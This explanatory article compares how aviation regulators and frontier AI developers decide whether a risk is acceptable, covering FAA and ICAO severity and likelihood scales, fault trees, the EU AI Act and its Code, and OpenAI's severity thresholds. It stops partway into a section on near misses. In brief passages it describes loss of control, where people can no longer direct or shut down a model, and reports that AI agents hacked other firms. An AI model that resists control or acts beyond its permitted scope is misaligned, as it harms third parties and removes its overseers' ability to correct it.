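# How aviation and frontier AI decide whether a risk is acceptable: risk matrices, ALARP and systemic-risk criteria

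## What accepting a risk means in aviation and in frontier AI

Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead with an activity although some chance of harm remains. Airlines and aviation authorities make such decisions constantly, because no safeguard makes flying perfectly safe, and over the decades they have developed a procedure for making them. Analysts grade how severe a possible harm would be and how often to expect it, then compare the result with a rule fixed in advance. They add safeguards where the rule calls for them and refer the remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face a similar decision each time they release one. Several have published procedures for making it since 2023, and since August 2025 European Union law has required frontier developers to assess and mitigate the most serious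 risks.

### A cracked landing gear and a model that can hack

Suppose an airline's mechanics find cracks in the landing gear of several aircraft of the same type. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, would call the cracked gear a hazard. Its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), an internal order known as 8040.4C, defines a hazard as any condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. The harm, or "effect", would occur if the gear gave way in a hard landing. One hazard can have several effects. The aircraft might slide to a stop with a scraped belly, or it might catch fire with people on board.

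Severity is how bad each of these effects would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable or frequent it is per unit of exposure. For a gear collapse, the FAA advises counting flights instead of flight hours, since time in the air has no bearing on it. One aircraft may land once in twelve hours, while another on very short hops lands twelve times an hour. Counted per flight hour, the same weakness in the gear would appear to cause accidents 144 times as often on the short-hop aircraft.

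Risk combines severity and likelihood. A safeguard, which the FAA calls a "control" or a "mitigation" interchangeably, is anything that lowers either one. Here the airline could inspect the gear more often, or replace it after a set number of landings. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the chosen safeguards in place.

Risk acceptance, in this case, is the decision to let the aircraft fly with that residual risk. Under the FAA's definition, the responsible official accepts a risk by authorising the operation without further mitigation. Managers can therefore accept a risk without meaning to. If they know of a hazard in an existing operation and let the operation continue, the FAA counts the risk as accepted even if nobody has signed for it. A planned change, however, cannot go ahead without a signature. Even after a decision to replace the gear, if the work takes two months and the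 aircraft keep flying in the meantime, somebody has accepted the unreduced risk for those two months. The FAA defines safety as the state in which the risk of harm is acceptable, so calling an operation safe involves a judgement about how much risk is too much.

The same terms roughly fit an AI model. Suppose a new language model is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. This ability is the hazard, though it also helps people who repair software. Harm would occur if attackers used the model to shut down a hospital network or part of a power grid. Severity depends on how many systems fail and for how long, and likelihood is the chance of such an attack over a set period, such as a year on the market. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or offer the strongest version only to vetted users. Some attackers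 will still find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusals, and some will pass the vetting. When the developer releases the model anyway, it accepts that residual risk. This case has no obvious counterpart to the landing, a unit of exposure that everyone already counts.

### Three sets of aviation rules

Writers who recommend "aviation's approach" to other industries may mean any of three different instruments, which share much of their vocabulary but bind different people.

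Aircraft certification rules cover an aircraft's design, including whether the landing gear is strong enough as designed. In the United States, these rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a manufacturer has to show that a new type of aircraft complies with them before the FAA will certify it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Under Annex 19 to its founding convention, states are to require airlines, airports and other service providers to run a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding, assessing, controlling and monitoring safety risks. ICAO's Safety Management Manual explains how to do this. The manual is guidance, not law, so its risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, is a template for organisations to adapt. Our airline would use its own SMS to decide whether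 to ground the aircraft with cracked gear, inspect them daily or carry on.

Amendment 2 to the annex, applicable since 26 November 2026, mostly concerns states' own safety programmes. It turns several recommendations into duties, including periodic assessment of service providers' systems, according to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). The amendment also extends the SMS requirement to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, the firms that maintain those aircraft, and certified heliports. At the end of November 2026, ICAO still listed the fourth edition of the manual, which predates the amendment. ICAO has also published a separate Safety Intelligence Manual on collecting and analysing safety data.

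Order 8040.4C governs only some of the FAA's own decisions. The FAA signed it in September 2023, to take effect 18 months later. Its specific requirements apply when a safety issue or planned change affects more than one of the agency's main offices, such as the Air Traffic Organization and the Aviation Safety office. An office can use its own method for an issue that affects no other office. For example, FAA engineers assessing a safety problem in a certified airliner may use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They need not translate the result into the order's matrices unless the issue is serious enough for agency-wide tracking.

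The order also has to cover two different jobs. As a provider of air traffic control, the FAA can close a route or switch off a system itself. As a regulator, it works through rules and approvals, and airlines and manufacturers remain responsible for managing their own risks. In the landing-gear case, the order would therefore apply only to the FAA's response, and only if that response involved several offices. It does not govern how the airline runs its own assessment.

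### Developers' frameworks, Article 55 and the Code

AI developers began by writing their own rules, in published policies called frontier frameworks. A framework sets out how the developer will assess severe risks from its models and decide whether to proceed. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

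The EU's AI Act added legal duties for providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement at the start of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the guidance. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

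That guidance is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter (the Code) applies only to those under Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the whole document is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code of practice. Other providers have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance some other way. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission also promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they adhere to the code of practice.

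In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. Many signatories are small firms, which presumably signed for the other two chapters. Meta is the most conspicuous absence. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

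Article 55's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It acts through its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls among these powers, and notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

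The AI Office has started to use these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to providers, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases.

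### The two decisions, step by step

Under the FAA's order, a planned change or a newly discovered hazard sets the process going. A failing safeguard does the same.

1. Analysts describe the system and identify its hazards.
2. They estimate the severity and likelihood of each hazard's effects.
3. They plot the results on a risk matrix and compare them with the acceptance criterion, the rule fixed in advance for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
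4. If a risk fails, they design safeguards and predict the residual risk as if those safeguards were already working, and they repeat this until the prediction passes.
5. Managers, who are not acting as analysts here, decide whether to accept the residual risk.
6. The responsible office monitors whether the safeguards perform as predicted.

A risk may still be unacceptable at step 5 of the chain. The FAA acknowledges that it may lack the legal authority, the technology or a cost-effective remedy to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. It must then record its reasoning, apply the controls it has and keep monitoring the risk.

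A signatory of the Code follows a similar sequence, at the latest before it places a model on the EU market. It repeats the sequence when something important changes, such as the model's abilities or the tools it can use, and runs lighter checks in between.

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
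2. It analyses each risk, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It applies the acceptance criteria that it has set in its own framework, with a safety margin, an allowance for error and change.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again from the identification of risks.
5. If they are acceptable, it may proceed. It justifies the decision to the AI Office in a document called the Model Report.

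Like aviation, the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. In the glossary that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the nearest equivalent to aviation's "hazard" is a "systemic risk source", a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk alone or together with others. These factors include a model's abilities and tendencies, as well as circumstances such as weak security or the number of users.

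The table below roughly matches the parts of the decision in aviation to those in frontier AI. ALARP, in the fourth row, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a test under which an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the resources needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

| Part of the decision | Aviation | Frontier AI under the Code | Taken up under |
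|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Fixed classes, from minimal to catastrophic in the FAA's order | An estimate in a format the developer chooses | How severity of harm is graded |
| Likelihood | A probability, usually per flight hour | A probability, in words or numbers | Where aviation's likelihood figures come from; Why likelihood is hard to estimate for frontier AI |
| Acceptance criterion | A region of the risk matrix | Mainly tiers of model capability, with a safety margin | How a risk matrix sorts risks into regions; How the EU Code has developers judge acceptability; How developers' own frameworks decide whether to proceed |
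| Further reduction | Safeguards for risks that fail the criterion, and in some regimes the ALARP test | Safeguards until the risks are acceptable | How the ALARP test works; Whether AI developers must reduce risk below the acceptance line |
| Acceptance | Managers, at a level that depends on the risk | The developer, which reports its reasons to the AI Office | Who may accept residual risk in aviation; Who accepts residual risk at an AI developer |

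## How severity of harm is graded

An analyst has to rate how bad each possible outcome would be before plotting it on a risk matrix. Cracked landing gear, for example, can lead to a scraped fuselage or to a fire with people on board. The FAA and ICAO both offer five severity classes. OpenAI instead uses a single threshold to separate severe harm from everything else, and sets it far above the point where aviation's worst class begins.

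### Aviation's five classes

The FAA grades severity by deaths, injuries and damage to aircraft. ICAO's manual gives an example scale with nearly the same class names, and ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) reproduces that scale with advice on adapting it. In the table, the "loss" of an aircraft means it is destroyed or not worth repairing. An effect falls into an FAA class if it meets any one of the items listed for that class.

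| Class | FAA's order | ICAO's example scale |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 or more deaths; loss of a crewed aircraft with at least 1 death | Destruction of aircraft or equipment; multiple deaths |
| Hazardous | 1–2 deaths without loss of a crewed aircraft; loss of a crewed aircraft without deaths; 3 or more serious injuries | Large reduction in safety margins; distress or workload so heavy that staff cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely; serious injury; major equipment damage |
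| Major | 1–2 serious injuries; 3 or more minor injuries; substantial damage to a crewed aircraft; loss of a drone of at least 55 pounds | Significant reduction in safety margins; staff less able to cope with adverse conditions; serious incident; injury |
| Minor | 1–2 minor injuries; minor damage to a crewed aircraft; substantial damage to a drone of at least 55 pounds | Nuisance; operating limitations; use of emergency procedures; minor incident |
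| Minimal (ICAO: negligible) | Negligible safety effect | Few consequences |

An FAA analyst would rate each outcome of the gear collapse separately. If the aircraft slides to a stop with substantial damage and nobody has more than bruises, the effect is major. If the aircraft is damaged beyond repair, the effect is hazardous, and if one passenger also dies, it is catastrophic.

The FAA rewrote its classes for the 2023 order to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that every effect falls into exactly one class. The order is mainly for problems that several FAA offices share, and a common scale helps only if they would all put the same accident in the same class. An office could choose the lower rating wherever classes overlapped, and would have to improvise wherever there was a gap. The classes are mutually exclusive only if an accident's worst effect determines its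 class, because a crash with three deaths and one sprained wrist would otherwise be both catastrophic and minor.

ICAO's example scale has no class that fits a single death with no damage to the aircraft, such as a mechanic killed in an accident on the ground. One death is worse than the "serious injury" in the hazardous class but falls short of the "multiple deaths" in the catastrophic class. The FAA classes such an accident as hazardous.

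The same word can also mean different things on the two scales. If an airliner burns out after everyone has escaped, the effect is hazardous on the FAA scale but catastrophic on ICAO's, provided that destruction of the aircraft is enough on its own to meet ICAO's definition. If a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence, the effect is major on the FAA scale and hazardous on ICAO's. Readers therefore need to know which scale an airline used to interpret a report that it had two hazardous events.

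The ICAO and FAA scales differ most over events in which nobody gets hurt. Suppose an overworked crew misses a radio call, descends towards an occupied runway and pulls up just in time. On ICAO's scale, the lost safety margin is itself a harm, so the event could be major or hazardous. The FAA treats such near misses as precursors, which analysts may use to predict how often accidents of each class will happen. ICAO's approach captures danger that a casualty count would miss, but the boundary between a major and a hazardous loss of margin is vague, because only the words "significant" and "large" distinguish them.

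Even when a scale has exact boundaries, the analyst must decide which outcome to rate. ICAO defines severity as the harm that might "reasonably" occur, and acknowledges that people cannot rate uncertain consequences objectively. One analyst may rate the worst possible outcome and another the most plausible one. ICAO also describes the common mistake of considering only a harmless consequence and overlooking those that could realistically follow. Underrating severity can have grave results, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX (see "Who may accept residual risk in aviation").

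### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI has put numbers on severe harm twice, about a year apart, and the numbers are very different. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was being revised. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September to rate the hacking ability of its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

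OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI writes that systemic risk "includes" such cases, so smaller harms could also qualify. The company uses "systemic" to cover both catastrophic risk under the California act and systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

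The AI Act defines systemic risk without using figures. The risk must have a "significant impact" on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the impact must be able to spread at scale. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues quote this definition in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as the Code's legal basis.

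| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other harm | Severity classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, catastrophic | 3, or 1 with loss of a crewed aircraft | None | None | Top of five |
| ICAO's example, catastrophic | "Multiple" | None | Destruction of aircraft or equipment | Top of five |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 in one incident | $1 billion in one incident | Loss of control and manipulation, in words | One |
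| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition | One |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | "Significant impact" on the EU market | One |

OpenAI's lower threshold, 51 deaths, is 17 times the FAA's threshold of three. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's higher threshold is more than 600 times the FAA's. The deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, killed 583 people, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

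Aviation's top class is also broad. The Tenerife collision and a light-aircraft crash that kills three people are both catastrophic, although Tenerife killed nearly 200 times as many. But the number of people an airliner can carry limits how much death tolls within that class can differ. The harms in OpenAI's framework have no such limit. The company writes that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause "millions of deaths", and this falls in the same class as an attack that kills 2,000 people.

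Suppose a developer believed that two attacks each had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and that one would kill 2,000 people and the other 2 million. A grid with a single class for severe harm would put both in the same cell, even though the expected toll is 2 deaths a year from the smaller attack and 2,000 from the larger. The High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework do not separate them either, because those levels are based on what a model can do (see "How developers' own frameworks decide whether to proceed").

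Counting harm per incident can also miss harm spread across several incidents. If criminals used a model in ten attacks on hospitals and each attack killed 20 people, 200 people would die without any single incident passing 50 deaths. On the FAA's scale, each attack would be catastrophic, and the repetition would count as a higher likelihood.

### Harm that does not come in deaths or dollars

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks. Two of them, large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, lead fairly directly to deaths and damage. Under the Code, both include cases where a model makes an attack much easier to attempt or much more damaging. The other two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are harder to measure.

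Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The resulting harm could range from none to a disaster. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds a legal test by including cases where a model acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This makes the risk easier to recognise, but it puts theft and murder in the same category.

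The Preparedness Framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, including work on its own successors. OpenAI's concern is that new risks could emerge faster than its staff could find and deal with them, and it doesn't quantify this harm in deaths or dollars. The description closely resembles ICAO's hazardous class, in which staff are too overloaded to do their jobs reliably. A developer could similarly grade loss of control by how much safety margin has been lost, for example by whether staff could still stop the model at once, only after several days, or not at all. The developer could then record a dangerous failure before anyone died, but the scale would need firmer boundaries than ICAO's "large" and "significant" reductions in safety margins.

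The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Its severity depends on more than the number of people affected, since a campaign that changed 100,000 votes could decide a close election but not a landslide.

OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations. Under the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure it and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow shift in public opinion would not easily meet those criteria. OpenAI included manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework a year later, but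 describes its approach as exploratory. It estimates severity and probability for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model for manipulation after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

Signatories must also consider damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, when they look for systemic risks beyond the four listed. They can at least count the victims, but a count does not show whether unfairly refusing loans to 10,000 people is a greater harm than wrongly imprisoning ten.

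Aviation organisations can grade harm crudely, without a unit of measurement, by ranking outcomes from bad to worse. One of the customised scales that ICAO offers as examples has separate rows for people, information, property, money, reputation and the organisation's ability to function. Damage to reputation ranges from a local mention that is quickly forgotten to a government inquiry or sustained bad press abroad.

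When a table grades different kinds of harm in the same severity columns, the people who draw it up are putting a monetary value on a death, perhaps without noticing. ICAO's example places a single death in the same column as the loss of more than 10 percent of a budget. OpenAI's thresholds imply similar values. One equates 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death. Another, on the lowest reading of the Preparedness Framework, equates 2,000 deaths with $200 billion, or $100 million per death. There is no sign that OpenAI meant either figure as a price, and the fivefold difference suggests that it did not.

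The Code requires signatories to estimate severity, but they may express it as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a range of damage in euros. Samwald and colleagues illustrate the range as "X-Y EUR damage" and leave the figures to the developer. Two companies could therefore both report a "critical" risk and mean quite different levels of harm.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents may look like a severity scale. They run from when a developer learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

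| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

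The order of the four groups makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity. Authorities may still be able to stop a power failure from spreading or a stolen model from circulating, but they can't reverse a death. A developer that copied the groups into the severity column of a risk matrix would get that column wrong, because it would rank a data breach without victims as worse than a death, and one death as equal to a thousand.

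### One high threshold or a graded scale

OpenAI says it sets its severity threshold so high because it wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and because its other safeguards deal with many of the harms below the threshold. This is reasonable for a company whose products can go wrong in many small ways, since a committee that also had to review every offensive answer would have less time for risks such as a pandemic. The approach has a partial precedent in aviation, where some FAA offices define no severity classes below hazardous.

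Uncertainty is another reason to use a single threshold. The death toll of an engineered disease would depend on how it spread, how soon doctors recognised it and whether a vaccine existed. If analysts cannot tell whether 3,000 or 300,000 people would die, they can only guess which side of a class boundary at 30,000 the toll would fall on. They may also cheat to get a risk into a lower class. ICAO reports that inspectors often find organisations adjusting definitions or data until a risk falls in the green part of the matrix. A single threshold leaves fewer boundaries to argue over, although the whole grading then depends on which side of it a risk falls.

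But OpenAI's reason supports a high minimum severity, and the framework could still divide harms above that minimum into several classes. With only one class, the severity rating gives no reason to spend more on preventing millions of deaths than on preventing thousands. People at the company surely see the difference, but they have to rely on their own judgement to account for it, and outsiders cannot check that judgement.

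Leaving out the lower classes also loses information about small harms, which are far more common than disasters and provide much of the warning in aviation. A developer that records near misses and minor attacks on a common scale can see whether they are becoming more serious. OpenAI does determine the severity of safety incidents under its incident-response plan, so it seems to grade past harm more finely than the possible harm it considers when deciding whether to accept a risk.

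A graded severity scale for AI would not need many classes. Severity could rise in tenfold steps, as most of the FAA's likelihood scale does. Six such steps from the FAA's figure of three deaths would reach 3 million. An analyst would need to estimate the death toll only to within a factor of ten. Even that may not be possible for a new pathogen, in which case the analyst should enter a range of classes.

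## Where aviation's likelihood figures come from

After rating how bad a landing-gear collapse would be, analysts estimate how often to expect one. Past accidents rarely provide enough data, because most hazards have caused few or none. Analysts therefore combine accident counts with calculation and expert opinion. Aviation's most famous figure, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is a target. Engineers use calculations to show that a design meets it, and test flights could not confirm the result.

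### Calculation, counting and judgement

The FAA distinguishes three kinds of data for estimating a likelihood and illustrates them with the chance of rolling two sixes. Analytical data come from logic, which gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Empirical data come from throwing the dice many times and counting. Judgmental data are the reasoned opinion of someone who knows about dice. The FAA considers any data better than none, but it prefers analytical data, then empirical, then judgmental. It expects the margin of error to be smallest for analytical data and largest for judgmental data, which are subject to personal bias. For empirical data, the margin depends on the sample size.

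Calculated likelihoods should be preferred to other estimates only if the calculation matches the real system. For two independent dice, the calculated chance of two sixes is 1/36. If a hidden link made both dice always show the same face, the chance would be 1/6, and a few dozen throws would reveal the error. The FAA partly allows for this by asking analysts to check whether their analytical data fit the system as it was, is and will be, and to add other data where needed.

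In guidance on applying the order, the FAA (2024) treats a single analyst's qualitative judgement as no more than an opinion, and asks for a team of experts if decision makers are to rely on it. Under the order itself, analysts may not use the lowest of the seven likelihood categories if their analysis rests largely on judgement.

The table shows those categories beside a second scale from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on certifying the systems of large aircraft.

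| Chance per flight hour | Term in the FAA's order | Frequency at 10 million flight hours a year | Term in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 or more | Frequent | More than once every 4 days | Probable |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Infrequent | Every 4 days to every month | Remote |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Extremely infrequent | Every month to every year | Remote |
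| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Remote | Every 1 to 10 years | Extremely remote |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Extremely remote | Every 10 to 100 years | Extremely remote |
| 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion | Improbable | Every 100 to 1,000 years | Extremely improbable |
| Less than 1 in 10 billion | Extremely improbable | Less than once in 1,000 years | Extremely improbable |

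The cap on judgement is loose, because a panel without any measurements may still call an accident "improbable", meaning that it would happen once every 100 to 1,000 years at 10 million flight hours a year. No expert has enough experience to tell such a rate from one ten times higher. The FAA lets analysts ignore any effect with a probability below 1 in 100 billion, and the cap usefully stops a panel from dismissing a hazard this way on opinion alone.

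The two scales also use the same words for different rates. A "remote" failure in a certification document may happen a hundred times as often as a "remote" effect under the order.

### Flight hours as the denominator

The FAA calculates the likelihood of an effect by dividing the number of times it occurs, or analysts expect it to occur, by the flight hours exposed to the hazard. Airlines already record their hours, so the denominator is usually easy to find. The FAA counts about 18 million flight hours and 9 million flights a year for US airlines between 2009 and 2018.

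The analyst still has to decide which flight hours to count. Suppose a faulty instrument can mislead pilots only when they fly on instruments, and it has done so four times. The fleet flew 16 million hours in that period, 2 million of them on instruments. Over those 2 million exposed hours, the rate is 1 in 500,000, which is "infrequent". Over all hours, it is 1 in 4 million, which is "extremely infrequent". The FAA asks for the exposed hours, so an analyst who used all hours would put the risk in too low a category.

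Converting a rate per flight hour into a calendar rate takes one multiplication. In an example in the FAA's order, aircraft fly 100,000 hours a week, and an effect has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour:

100,000 hours a week × 0.00001 per hour = 1 occurrence a week

Dividing one occurrence a week by 100,000 hours a week gives back the hourly rate of one in 100,000. At 18 million hours a year, an event with an hourly rate of one in a billion would happen about once in 56 years. If traffic doubled, it would happen about once in 28 years, although each flight would be as safe as before.

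Some failures matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. Under the order, analysts convert a rate per flight into a rate per hour by using the average length of a flight. If flights average two hours, one event in a million flights becomes one in 2 million hours. Certification is stricter, because the FAA tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. Otherwise a long-haul aircraft could have landing systems several times less reliable than those of a short-haul aircraft and still meet the same target.

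### How Concorde's designers got to one in a billion

The certification target applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", a state of the aircraft, caused by failures or errors, that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. An example is losing all control of the tail surfaces. According to the FAA's history of the target, British regulators derived it in three steps, beginning in the 1960s with the supersonic airliner Concorde.

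1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them, so accidents from systems should happen no more than once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each one gets a hundredth of that allowance.

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The first step resembles a measurement, the second was a rough estimate, and the third was a simplification made for convenience. For Concorde, regulators had limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 1 in 10 million. Adding up the probability of every condition proved onerous, so they assumed there were 100 conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same derivation in its guidance, AMC 25.1309, and calls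 the assumption of 100 arbitrary.

The starting figure varies between accounts. The trade magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, of which systems would have caused four per 10 million hours. In that account, regulators set the limit at one per 10 million hours to make flying safer, whereas in the FAA's they held new aircraft to the existing record. The two starting figures may cover different accidents, since the FAA refers only to severe ones.

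The target is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 60,000 hours per aircraft before retirement, or 60 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times over those hours. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, the fleet would be expected to have six catastrophic accidents. Real designs do better when many of their failure conditions are well below the limit.

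The FAA warns manufacturers against relying on the number alone and does not treat it as a goal for accident rates. Even if a calculation meets the target, the design does not pass if experience shows that the failure can happen. No single failure must be catastrophic, however improbable, except in rare cases where any experienced engineer would agree that the part could not fail that way. Manufacturers cannot use probability calculations to justify these exceptions.

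The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe. But those aircraft also had to survive any single failure, so their safety record supports the two requirements together and cannot show how much the likelihood values contributed.

### A fault tree with two channels

Engineers often draw a fault tree to show that a failure condition meets the target. They put the condition at the top and work down through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities (an OR gate). If several have to happen together, they multiply them (an AND gate), provided the failures are independent.

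Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic channels that move its tail surfaces, and it needs at least one of them to land. Each channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours. For a flight of one hour that starts with both channels working, the tree has one AND gate:

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

The aircraft loses both channels once in 10 billion hours, ten times less often than the target allows. Both parts are ordinary, and engineers could measure the failure rate of each within a reasonable time, which is why aviation can estimate the likelihood of events that nobody has ever seen.

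Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a fire where the two pipes run side by side, or a mechanic who fills both with the wrong fluid. The tree needs an OR gate with a second branch:

10^-10 + (0.01 × 10^-5) ≈ 10^-7

The aircraft now loses both channels about once in 10 million hours. That rate alone equals the total allowed for all 100 conditions. Making each channel's separate faults ten times rarer would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for 99.9 percent of the rate. To meet the target, the engineers would have to show that fewer than about one failure in 10,000 affects both channels.

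Hidden failures have a similar effect. If the second channel is a backup that can fail unnoticed, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, there is up to a 1 in 100 chance that it has already failed when the first channel fails. The result is again about 1 in 10 million. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to keep the chance that one is present to 1 in 1,000 or less. With a first channel as unreliable as this one, the chance has to be 1 in 10,000, which would mean a check every 10 hours.

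The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. To find shared causes, engineers study which equipment sits close together in each part of the aircraft, what an outside event (such as a bird strike or a burst tyre) could damage at once, and which mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect every channel.

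Safety analyses can still miss a single event that disables several systems at once. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. The FAA deals with engine bursts of this kind under design rules separate from the one-in-a-billion calculation.

The figures at the bottom of the tree are uncertain too. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for an accurate result, and it accepts up to about three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. Engineers also use a part's failure rate in its middle years, after early defects have shown up and before the part wears out, so they have to make sure airlines replace it in time.

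Manufacturers may take the probability of certain operating conditions from a list in the FAA's guidance without further justification. The list has two figures for how often an aircraft gets slow enough during a flight to need its stall warning. The older one is 1 in 100 flights. The newer one, from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 4 in a million. Engineers' estimates of how often a broken stall warning would matter could therefore differ by a factor of 2,500, depending on which figure they use. Where the list has no accepted data, as for air colder than −70 °C, manufacturers must justify their own figure or assume that the condition is certain to occur.

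Aviation's likelihood figures largely leave out human error, because the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If pilots could recognise a failure and would not be overloaded by responding to it, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. This avoids inventing a number for human error, but assuming that pilots respond correctly is mathematically the same as setting their error rate to zero.

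### Near misses in place of accidents

Airlines, airports and air traffic controllers deal with hazards that fault trees don't cover well, such as two aircraft on the same runway. Collisions are rare, but close calls happen often enough to be counted, and the FAA accepts them as precursors.

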